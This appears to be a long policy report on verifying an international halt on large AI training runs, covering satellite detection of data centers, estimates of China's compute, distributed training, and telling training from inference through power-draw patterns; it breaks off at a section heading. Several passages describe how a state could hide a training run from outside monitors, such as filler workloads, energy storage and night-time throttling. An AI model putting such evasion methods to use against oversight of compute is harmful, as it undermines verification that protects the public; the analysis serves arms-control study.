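Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news reports, company announcements or databases, and then looks at satellite images. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they only had to search images of that county. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

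Without a tip about where to look, one analyst would need about 260 years to search all of China once, at the rate of 100 square kilometers a day given in Stanford HAI's announcement. Software can do much of the sorting, but people still have to check what it flags. Once analysts have an address, they can order a new image every few weeks and compare it with the last one. War on the Rocks, an American website on defense policy, points out that an agreement could require data centers to hand over usage logs "once identified". If governments had to declare their large sites, their rivals could spend most of their effort watching those sites and search only for undeclared ones.

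### How much computing power China has

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 GW of data-center capacity in China, spread over 1,000 facilities and 60 operators. They wrote the report for SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying data, and they say published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the capacity, but it is private and files no public accounts. Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW sites in under 12 months, so an analyst who checked a region once a year could miss an entire project.

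The 24 GW covers data centers of every kind. The most detailed public count of AI chips alone is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 made in China, and 1,026,000 in other countries that Chinese companies can use remotely.

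A companion article from ChinaTalk works backward from use and also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that serving users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents continuously busy. Since chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, China would need 431,000 H100-equivalents for that work, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumes that only a fifth of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, and multiplies the total by five.

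The two writers compared results only after finishing, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The one-fifth figure comes largely from conversations, and plausible values from 10 to 30 percent would give results from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, at 55 percent and again at 20 percent. Without the 55 percent allowance, the result would be about 1.8 million.

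| Estimate | Method | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | counts chips bought, smuggled, made and rented | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand | works backward from use | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply, without chips abroad | same count | 1.8 million | not given |
| Epoch AI, chips in China at the end of 2025 | implied by its smuggling estimate | about 2 million | not given |
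| Chinese government, end of 2025 | official speech | 0.8 or 1.6 million | not given |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That is close to ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China, but ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, and both based their smuggling estimates partly on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

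A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites the official figure from the speech, 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, but doesn't specify whether these are 8-bit or 16-bit operations. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the official total could be 800,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is 8-bit or 1.6 million if it is 16-bit. A halt that required governments to declare their computing power would have to specify the number format.

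Smuggling is one of the largest sources of doubt. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes between 10 and 80 percent. After prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are even harder to count, and satellites watching China would miss them. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 600,000 to 1.8 million of these, with the largest concentration in Southeast Asia. It asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

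Most Chinese data-center capacity probably does not power AI chips. At the power draw of an H100 server, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would need about 2.2 GW, or about 3.8 GW at the lower efficiency of the Huawei chips at Horinger. Either is a small part of the 24 GW of total capacity, although the chip and capacity counts are several months apart. An American analyst with a perfect map of Chinese data centers would still have to work out which ones held AI chips.

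### The smallest site that could break a halt

Whether these blind spots matter depends on how big a site has to be to carry out a forbidden run. Suppose that an H100 delivers 35 percent of its peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is a middling assumption, since Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 30 percent and MIRI's researchers use 50. In a year of 31.6 million seconds, one chip then does

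0.35 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 31.6 million ≈ 2.19 × 10²² FLOP.

Dividing the halt's limit by this number gives the number of chips needed for a one-year run. Each H100 draws 700 watts, which comes to about 1.22 kW of IT power when multiplied by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the other equipment.

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals that limit training compute. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷.

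| Limit (FLOP) | Proposals at this limit | H100s for a one-year run | IT power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft | 46 | 56 kW | like a small shop's air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 460 | 560 kW | like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 10²⁶ | none | 4,600 | 5.6 MW | distinctive only in some cases |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 46,000 | 56 MW | a large cooling plant |

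Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would need about 30 percent less power than this, and Huawei chips like those at Horinger about 70 percent more. A state that wanted to finish in three months would need four times the chips and power, while one that could wait two years would need half. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that developers today have little reason to let a run last more than about four and a half months, because a later run with better chips and software would overtake it. Under a strict halt, progress would slow and the longest sensible run would rise to about two years. Small sites would therefore be more useful to a state violating a halt than they are to AI companies now.

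*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites become unreliable for finding data centers smaller than about 10 MW. Above that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A 10,000-H100 data center can fit on 2,000 square meters, but its cooling plant would normally serve a much bigger building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings over about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 MW a data center can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and at 100 kW it fits in a 12-meter container. An inspector with electricity records would have similar trouble, because a steady 100 kW load looks like that of many ordinary businesses.

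The evidence for a 10 MW detection threshold is thin. It comes from a single classifier by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. Better methods could lower the threshold somewhat but are unlikely to reach 56 kW, about half of what one of Nvidia's standard racks draws.

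Satellite images and grid data are useful for detecting violations of a 10²⁷ FLOP training limit but nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴. Even a site training at 10²⁷ FLOP would be under 100 MW, and Epoch AI often misses data centers that small. An analyst would probably recognize the site in a photograph, but someone would first have to look at that part of the country.

The useful range would also shrink over time. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ after about two years to keep forbidding the same models, and the smallest site to watch for would fall from 56 MW to 5.6 MW. Rahman assumes that a strict halt would slow software improvement to 50 percent a year, in which case the same change would take nearly six years.

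### Training spread over several sites

The table assumes that the whole training run happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a run across locations. One developer can coordinate it across its own distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or many contributors can pool their computers without a central owner, as they did for a small model called INTELLECT-1.

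Big companies have been splitting training runs across data centers for some time. Google did so for Gemini 1 and 1.5, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Splitting a run this way does little to weaken outside monitoring, because each of the dozen sites would be about as large as Colossus 2.

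Training over ordinary internet connections would make construction and electricity use much weaker signs, because the sites could be small. But the chips normally exchange corrections after every step, which is difficult over slow connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. They found that the sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single site.

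Google DeepMind (2026) has since presented a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, which it says trained a model more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The method can also mix different generations of chips in one run. The company wants to use spare computers wherever they are, so the method is likely to improve whether or not anyone wants to break a halt.

The largest published model trained over the internet is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4, but almost half of MIRI's proposed limit. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the scale of internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will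 happen this decade, because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips. That obstacle would matter less to a government, which could buy the chips.

Money would limit a government too. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled a developer using only clusters too small for the draft agreement's original rules to cover. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. At Rahman's prices, the 4,600 H100s in the table above would cost about $230 million in a single hall, so using small clusters for the 10²⁶ run would cost more than ten times as much. The higher figures are uncertain because Rahman's estimates are based mostly on experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller AI models. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the draft that would nearly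 double the cost by limiting the memory, as well as the speed, of undeclared clusters.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This would matter most for halts with high limits. A cheat does not need to distribute a 10²⁴ FLOP run, because the 46 chips it requires are already invisible from orbit. A 10²⁷ FLOP run in a single hall would be conspicuous, but a cheat could split it among about a dozen of the 6 MW clusters that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide.

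### Why large secret sites are hard to keep

A government could try to hide a data center by using many small sites, a converted factory or an underground hall, but the chips would give off as much heat as anywhere else. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run lasting a year would produce as much heat as about 35,000 household fan heaters. An underground hall could not absorb that for long, so the heat would have to be released outside. Converted buildings also have to release their heat, which is why Colossus 2, a former warehouse, has chillers outside.

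Baker and colleagues observe that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could expose a hidden data center. This would work better against a country that imports its equipment than against China, where many suppliers answer to the government that would be breaking the halt.

Chips are the hardest part of a data center to obtain without leaving a record. Epoch AI could not match about 4.5 million of the world's H100-equivalents to a named company. It attributes 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

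An upper limit of a million chips is not very reassuring, since that many could do 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. But they would need about 1.2 GW, and nobody could plausibly hide a site bigger than Colossus 2. In the paper's judgment, a government actively hiding a site might succeed at 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, the danger would come mainly from chips hidden before the halt began, and the search would not have to start over each year.

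Workers could also reveal a secret site, which would need many of the trades that brought thousands of workers to Abilene. Spreading the work over small sites makes each one less visible but means more people know about it. MIRI argues that a large network of small sites would require technicians to visit tens of thousands of locations, and that no government could be sure every technician would keep quiet.

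The historical record is mixed. Western governments knew about the enrichment plant near Qom before Iran declared it. But the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons program it had promised not to have, and the West learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A biological laboratory gives off far less heat than a data center, so the Soviet case probably overstates how long a large computing site could stay secret, but it does show that a large workforce does not guarantee a leak.

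A government would therefore have to sign a halt knowing that its rival might have a hidden site of some size. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over underground nuclear tests in 1963, when they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. War on the Rocks describes the number each side wanted as a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. For a training halt, the acceptable uncertainty depends heavily on the compute limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which would not break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would need to detect that cluster, and even one a hundredth its size.

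## Telling training from inference and ordinary cloud work

A government that finds a large data center in a rival country still has to work out what the chips inside are doing. A training halt permits inference, and an operator can switch a data hall from inference to training by starting a different program, a change that satellite photographs would not show.

The same chips can do training and inference because the two share much of their arithmetic. Each training step begins by running data through the model to get its predictions. Inference repeats only this stage, once for each new piece of a reply. Some companies sell chips optimized for inference, but Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think developers could probably repurpose some of these for training without much effort. They estimate that developing and testing chips too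 inefficient for training would take at least two years.

### Who is using the building

The owner of a data center is often not the company whose models run there. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google's chips may be used for research at Google DeepMind, for choosing which advertisements people see, or by Anthropic, which rents some of them. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary business.

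Epoch AI often has to presume who uses a data center. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana holds about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and because many reports say that Amazon built it for Anthropic, Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. At least one industry analyst also assigns Amazon's Mississippi site, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which Epoch AI considers likely but less certain. Both sites are in the United States, where companies announce their contracts. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye could conclude only that the campus probably serves a diverse set of users. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and inference, so they don't show how the campus is used.

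Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and might not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. The first judgment now looks slightly too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's analysts have used cooling equipment to tell probable AI halls from ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that a photograph can tell a training hall from an inference hall.

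### Power density, location and cables

Horinger's North zone best illustrates what power density can show. It had so little cooling that Cottier and Bye left it out of their estimate, and the equipment did not change for at least six months, so Huawei was probably not about to add AI chips there.

Dense cooling suggests AI chips, but it doesn't show whether they train models or serve users. Sparse cooling doesn't rule out AI chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that air can cool some H100s, and they think a state could hide the difference in cooling fairly easily, for example by spreading its chips thinly over a large building. This would take more floor space and longer cables.

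Distance from users is a poorer clue, because a remote campus may be for either training or inference. Training can happen anywhere with power. Some cloud services, such as online games and video calls, need short delays and so tend to be near cities, but a chatbot can run much farther away. Light in a glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a data center 1,500 kilometers away adds only about 15 milliseconds to the round trip. No user would notice that delay in a 1,000-word reply that takes around ten seconds to produce. Companies build inference sites in remote places for the same reasons as training sites, chiefly cheap land and electricity.

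Network links would reveal more about a data center's work if outsiders could see them. Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers, using a network fast enough for all of them to work in step. An analyst might photograph the trench for such a link during construction, but the photograph would not show how many fibers went into it or what traffic they carried. Cloud companies also connect their buildings to keep spare copies of customers' data. The cables that matter most run between racks inside the buildings, where they can't be seen from outside.

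### Why training makes electricity demand swing

Electricity demand is the external sign most closely tied to what the chips are doing. Ordinary cloud data centers usually draw a stable load, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*. The load from a large training run fluctuates because thousands of chips work in lockstep.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, uses power readings from a real training job to explain why power draw swings during training. While the chips calculate, they draw close to their maximum power. When they stop to combine their corrections to the model, their draw can fall almost to its idle level, and then they all restart at once. Depending on the size of the job, this cycle can repeat more than once a second or only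 once every few tens of seconds. Saving a copy of the partly trained model causes further, less frequent dips. On the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues model a site whose load jumps between 50 and 100 percent of its rated power once a second, and they cite reports of swings from 10 to 100 percent. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that starting a job or recovering from a fault can change demand by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second.

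A site's power demand swings much more when its chips work in lockstep. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of 100,000 chips alternates between 700 watts and 100 watts. If they all switch together, the site's demand swings by 60 MW. If each chip switches at random times, independently of the others, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and total demand typically strays from its average by about 0.1 MW.

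Chatbot traffic is closer to the second case, because users send their requests independently and a small group of chips handles each one. Krajacic and colleagues therefore expect smaller power swings from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering research, lists both training and coordinated inference as sources of rapid swings, so the two differ in the size of their swings. A swing of a few megawatts could come from either, but a regular swing of tens of megawatts that lasts for days more probably comes from one very large job.

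A computing job that makes a data center's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle need not be training. A weather model spread over thousands of chips also stops at intervals to exchange results. *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes how other industries can produce similar signals. Electric arc furnaces, which melt steel, also run in cycles. A cryptocurrency mine in Texas and a data center in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, caused oscillations through interactions between control systems, regardless of what their computers were calculating.

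Sudden drops in demand are even less informative. On July 22, 2026, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a transmission line fault. Grid demand fell by about 3,000 MW, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas. A foreign analyst who saw only the demand curve might have thought that several companies had stopped a joint training run.

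### Who could measure the swings

Satellites could not detect the power swings of chips working in lockstep, because the heat passes through a large volume of water before it leaves the building, and the water evens it out. If a site's cooling loops held 1,000 tonnes of water, an extra 100 MW for half a second would warm them by about a hundredth of a degree. A thermal camera would show the same warm chillers with or without the swings.

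Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes these swings appearing first in a rack, then across the data center, and finally at its connection to the utility. An instrument at that connection would have to take many readings a second. Utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, as Choukse and colleagues note, and averages that long would erase the swings. In its May guideline, NERC recommends high-speed recorders at large sites so that grid companies can trace oscillations. If governments agreed to exchange the recordings, each could check the other's sites without entering a data hall.

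Without an agreement, a government might try to detect the swings from elsewhere on the rival's grid. Large disturbances travel a long way. The loss of load in Virginia caused a frequency spike across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation with a driving force of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators shut the plant down. Engineers have methods for finding the source of such oscillations, and a government might be able to take the measurements from its embassy, which is connected to the host country's grid.

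Detecting training from grid oscillations would work only for some sites. Krajacic and colleagues show that the size of the grid's response depends on where the site is and how close the rhythm of its power use comes to one of the grid's natural frequencies. Two data centers can partly cancel each other's effects. A strong oscillation might therefore lead analysts to a site, but the lack of one would not show that the rival had stopped training.

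### How operators smooth the swings away

Grid companies want the power swings eliminated for reasons unrelated to arms control. Long transmission lines and neighboring power plants tend to oscillate at frequencies up to about 2.5 cycles a second. Most of the energy in the swings that Choukse and colleagues recorded was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. A data center whose power draw keeps swinging at one of these frequencies can make the oscillation grow, and swings at higher frequencies can damage turbine shafts.

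On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert listing seven actions that grid companies must take on computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that sudden load reductions and large oscillations occurred within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection rules that limit how much a site's power may vary, including at particular frequencies.

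Operators have three main ways to comply. One is to give the chips filler work whenever training pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program that runs pointless matrix multiplications, and they reduced the resulting slowdown in training to less than 5 percent. Oracle uses a similar method, with a probe that detects an idle chip within about five milliseconds.

Another method is to set a minimum power level in the chip itself. In a simulation based on the real training job, a floor at 90 percent of maximum power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Since the chips can briefly exceed their rated maximum, their power can still vary by at least 20 percent of that maximum, or about 14 MW for 100,000 chips of 700 watts.

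The last method is to store energy in the rack, charging during the pauses and discharging while the chips calculate. This wastes little energy and can smooth out most of the remaining variation in power draw. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the capacitors built into its GB300 racks for this purpose. The racks also lower their power gradually when a job ends, which hides the end of a run.

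Choukse and colleagues say the filler program may need adjusting for each new job to keep its power patterns "well hidden". They were trying to protect turbines, but a government that wanted to hide a training run would need the same program. The operator of any large AI site has good reason to install one, so a rival can't treat a flat load as suspicious. A site with the newest racks may also have a flat load whatever work it is running.

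Even if energy storage smoothed the building's power draw, a sensor between the storage and the chips would still record the pauses. Filler work would disguise the pauses in that sensor's readings too. An inspector would then need the devices and supervised recordings that Scher and Thiergart propose for checking workloads from inside.

### Demand by day and night

People ask a chatbot fewer questions at night, so a site that serves users in one country should draw less power then, while a training run continues around the clock. Power readings every 15 minutes would be enough to show the difference, and so would repeated thermal images if it were large.

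Even these readings can be hard to get. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) found that American grid operators may not be able to see the demand of individual large sites. Reliability standards did not require the sites to supply usage profiles, and the data operators did have often lacked hourly detail. If Washington promised Beijing hourly figures for every large American data center, it would have to start collecting some of them.

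A steady load through the night would be weak evidence of training. Idle chips lose money, so operators have reason to fill quiet hours with work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk. A service with users on several continents gets requests at all hours, and AI agents keep working while their owners sleep. Scher and Thiergart expected data centers in general to stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly.

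The daily rhythm of inference is also easy to fake. An operator who cut a training run's speed by 40 percent for eight hours each night would lose about 13 percent of the work, so a nine-day run would take a little over ten days. Scher and Thiergart give an example with a longer delay, in which training uses 40 percent of a chip's theoretical speed and inference uses 20 percent. Slowing training to match inference would double the length of the run, which they think a determined state might accept. They note that earlier studies identified workloads from signals like these, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier.

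Power demand can also change in steps when an operator starts or stops a large job or moves it to another site, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). If one site's demand fell as another's rose by the same amount, an analyst could guess that work had moved between them, but not what kind of work it was.

### Inference that is part of training

These clues all depend on training and inference being separate activities. Developers have been combining them, above all through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take far more computation than the adjustments because a model may write thousands of words for each attempt.

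In 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered a future in which most of the cost of training came from inference that creates high-quality data, and only a small part from adjusting the model itself. They warned that limiting the network links between chips, their preferred way of blocking large training runs, might then do little to slow a developer. Chips generating data don't need to exchange corrections to the model, so they can work in small groups and send back text. They could be spread across a dozen ordinary inference sites, each with the irregular power demand of a chatbot service. Only the site that adjusts the model would show the power swings of synchronized training, and it could be fairly small.

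Whether a developer had broken the halt could then depend on the halt's wording. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer spends 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on generating attempts and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on adjusting the model. If the limit covers only the adjustments, the developer has used half of it. If it covers both, the developer has used four and a half times the limit. The broader reading is more sensible, because the developer generates the attempts only to improve the model. But it would forbid some inference and permit the rest, and no one could distinguish the two from outside the building. Inspectors would have to trace the generated text to see whether it went to a customer or was used to train a model.

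A company can use thousands of copies of an existing model as agents to write code, run small experiments and look for better training methods. This is inference, so a halt defined by training FLOP would allow it. If the agents found a method that needed a third of the computation, the company could later train a much stronger model under the same limit. MIRI's draft agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research as well as training. Compliance with that rule would be even harder to judge from a building's electricity use, because agents doing research draw power much like a model doing customer service.

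### How companies divide their computing

A rival that knew what share of a company's computing normally went to training could at least estimate how much would have to change when a halt began. Companies seldom publish that share. OpenAI disclosed a total of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but that figure does not separate research from serving users.

The best public estimate of how an AI company divides its computing between training and inference is for Anthropic. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and says that most of its computing costs went to research and training. Epoch AI attributes 20 to 25 percent of the revenue from inference on Anthropic's models to sales through cloud companies, and thinks these sales used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing. Together, the two figures imply that all inference took 40 to 50 percent.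 This estimate is loose because it assumes that revenue is proportional to computing use, and the share may have changed since 2025 as more people used the models. "Research and training" also includes many small experiments that a halt with a high limit would permit.

Suppose that half of Anthropic's computing went to research and training when a halt began. Epoch AI estimates that the company had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so about 500,000 would need new work. Running at 35 percent of their theoretical speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 17 days. If Anthropic complied with the halt, it would probably use them to serve customers instead, so Chinese analysts watching its sites would see roughly the same power load whether or not training had stopped. The analysts could be confident that it had stopped only if the chips were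 shut down, and Anthropic would then be paying for idle chips to reassure the Chinese government.

### Which clues could support an accusation

The most incriminating outside evidence would be power draw that swings regularly by tens of megawatts, for days, at a site its government had declared inference-only. The size of the swing also gives a minimum size for the job, because a group of chips can't vary its draw by more than its full power. At about 1.22 kW of IT power per H100, a 60 MW swing needs at least 49,000 H100s working together.

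At 35 percent of their theoretical speed, 49,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about eight hours. They would need 34 days to reach 10²⁶ and more than 11 months to reach 10²⁷. A recording of one day's power swings could therefore support an accusation under a strict halt, but under a loose one it would justify only asking what the job was and how long it would run. Even under a strict halt, the rival could answer that the chips were simulating the weather or a nuclear explosion, and its accuser would need to see the logs to refute that. If power use at two distant sites rose and fell together for days, the most likely explanation would be a single job shared between them, though that job might still be permitted.

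Electricity use could also expose a false declaration without showing what the chips were computing. A site that draws more power than its declared equipment can use must contain something undeclared. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing expected and actual power, but warn that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers. The comparison is simplest when a government says it has switched off a site's chips, since any substantial load would contradict the claim.

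Dense cooling, a remote location, new fiber and a load that stays level all night justify further inquiry at most, because a company running only inference could have all four at the same site and would probably want them.

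## Capacity built during a halt for use afterwards

A company running only inference has good reasons to want more data centers, and its government may also want them for training after the halt. If the halt limits only training, a state could keep building without breaching it. When the halt expired or collapsed, the state might have several times the computing power it had at the signing, and it could switch all of it to training within days. How much this should worry the other government depends on how quickly its rival could act.

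### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the moment it decides to defect, to finish a forbidden training run. A state that starts with an empty field has to build the halls, connect the power and install the chips before the run can begin. If its halls are already full of working chips, only the run is left:

Run time = FLOP limit ÷ (0.35 × peak FLOP per second)

As before, the formula uses a training speed of 35 percent of the chips' peak. The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so they would need about 206 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, according to Cottier and Bye, and would need about 15 days for the same run. The table also uses the capacity that Epoch AI projects for each site.

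| Site | H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 5 hours | 21 days | 206 days |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 119 days |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 22 minutes | 36 hours | 15 days |
| Colossus 2, projected for early 2027 | 1,824,000 | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |

The Horinger times are rough because outsiders don't know for certain what chips are there. The longest run would take about four months at one end of Cottier and Bye's interval and about fifteen at the other. The table also leaves out the weeks that developers spend preparing data before a run and testing the model afterwards. A state planning to defect could prepare the data during the halt without breaking a limit on training.

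Breakout time shrinks as capacity grows, even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the shortest possible run has halved at the same pace. If that continued through a two-year halt, the 15 days would become about a day and a half.

The trend may slow, but projects already under way would provide much of the expected growth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If that holds for training, the same run on Rubin chips would take little more than a day.

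### How much warning construction gives

Building a data center takes far longer than any run in the table except Horinger's longest. Epoch AI found that the largest American sites need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2 was at the fast end. Workers began clearing land in late February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 946 MW of IT power by June 15, 2026. A forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP started that day would have finished at the end of June. A rival watching from the beginning would have had 16 months' notice, all but two weeks of it before the run began.

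But the builder can start training before the whole site is finished. Colossus 2's first cluster, with 278,000 H100-equivalents, was running by October 19, 2025, and could have done the same run in 60 days. That cuts the notice, from the start of land clearing to the end of the run, to less than ten months. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run on the cluster would have broken the halt in an hour and a half, less than eight months after land clearing began.

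Chinese construction times are harder to establish. At Horinger, the first AI building opened 20 months after land clearing began in October 2023. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW sites in under a year and that the country is largely free of power constraints. But Sean's *China Mobile AI Cards* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report in which industry sources say that a hall takes four to five months to build and its substation about 18 months to approve. Both accounts may be right, since approval can be slow even where electricity is plentiful. Sean also cites a count by the research firm CINNO of the AI computing projects it tracked in the third quarter. By value, only 13.6 percent had been delivered or started up, and 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation.

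In most American markets, building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months, while getting power takes four years on the national average (Lovely, 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). xAI avoided the wait for power by using gas turbines. Chips are the quickest part to get when they are in stock. One supplier promised China Mobile 4,096 AI cards within 30 days. For orders worth up to $1 billion, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates a wait of about half a year.

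A rival that completes the power connection during a halt therefore removes what is often the longest delay. It can also save time by converting an ordinary data center. According to GlobeSt, Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, with plans to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Analysts who had classified Prometheus as an ordinary site and stopped monitoring it would have missed most of the warning signs.

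Once the data halls are full of chips, watching construction no longer gives warning of a violation. The other government then has to detect the training run itself within a breakout time of days or weeks, and it can rarely do that from outside.

### From cleared land to idle chips

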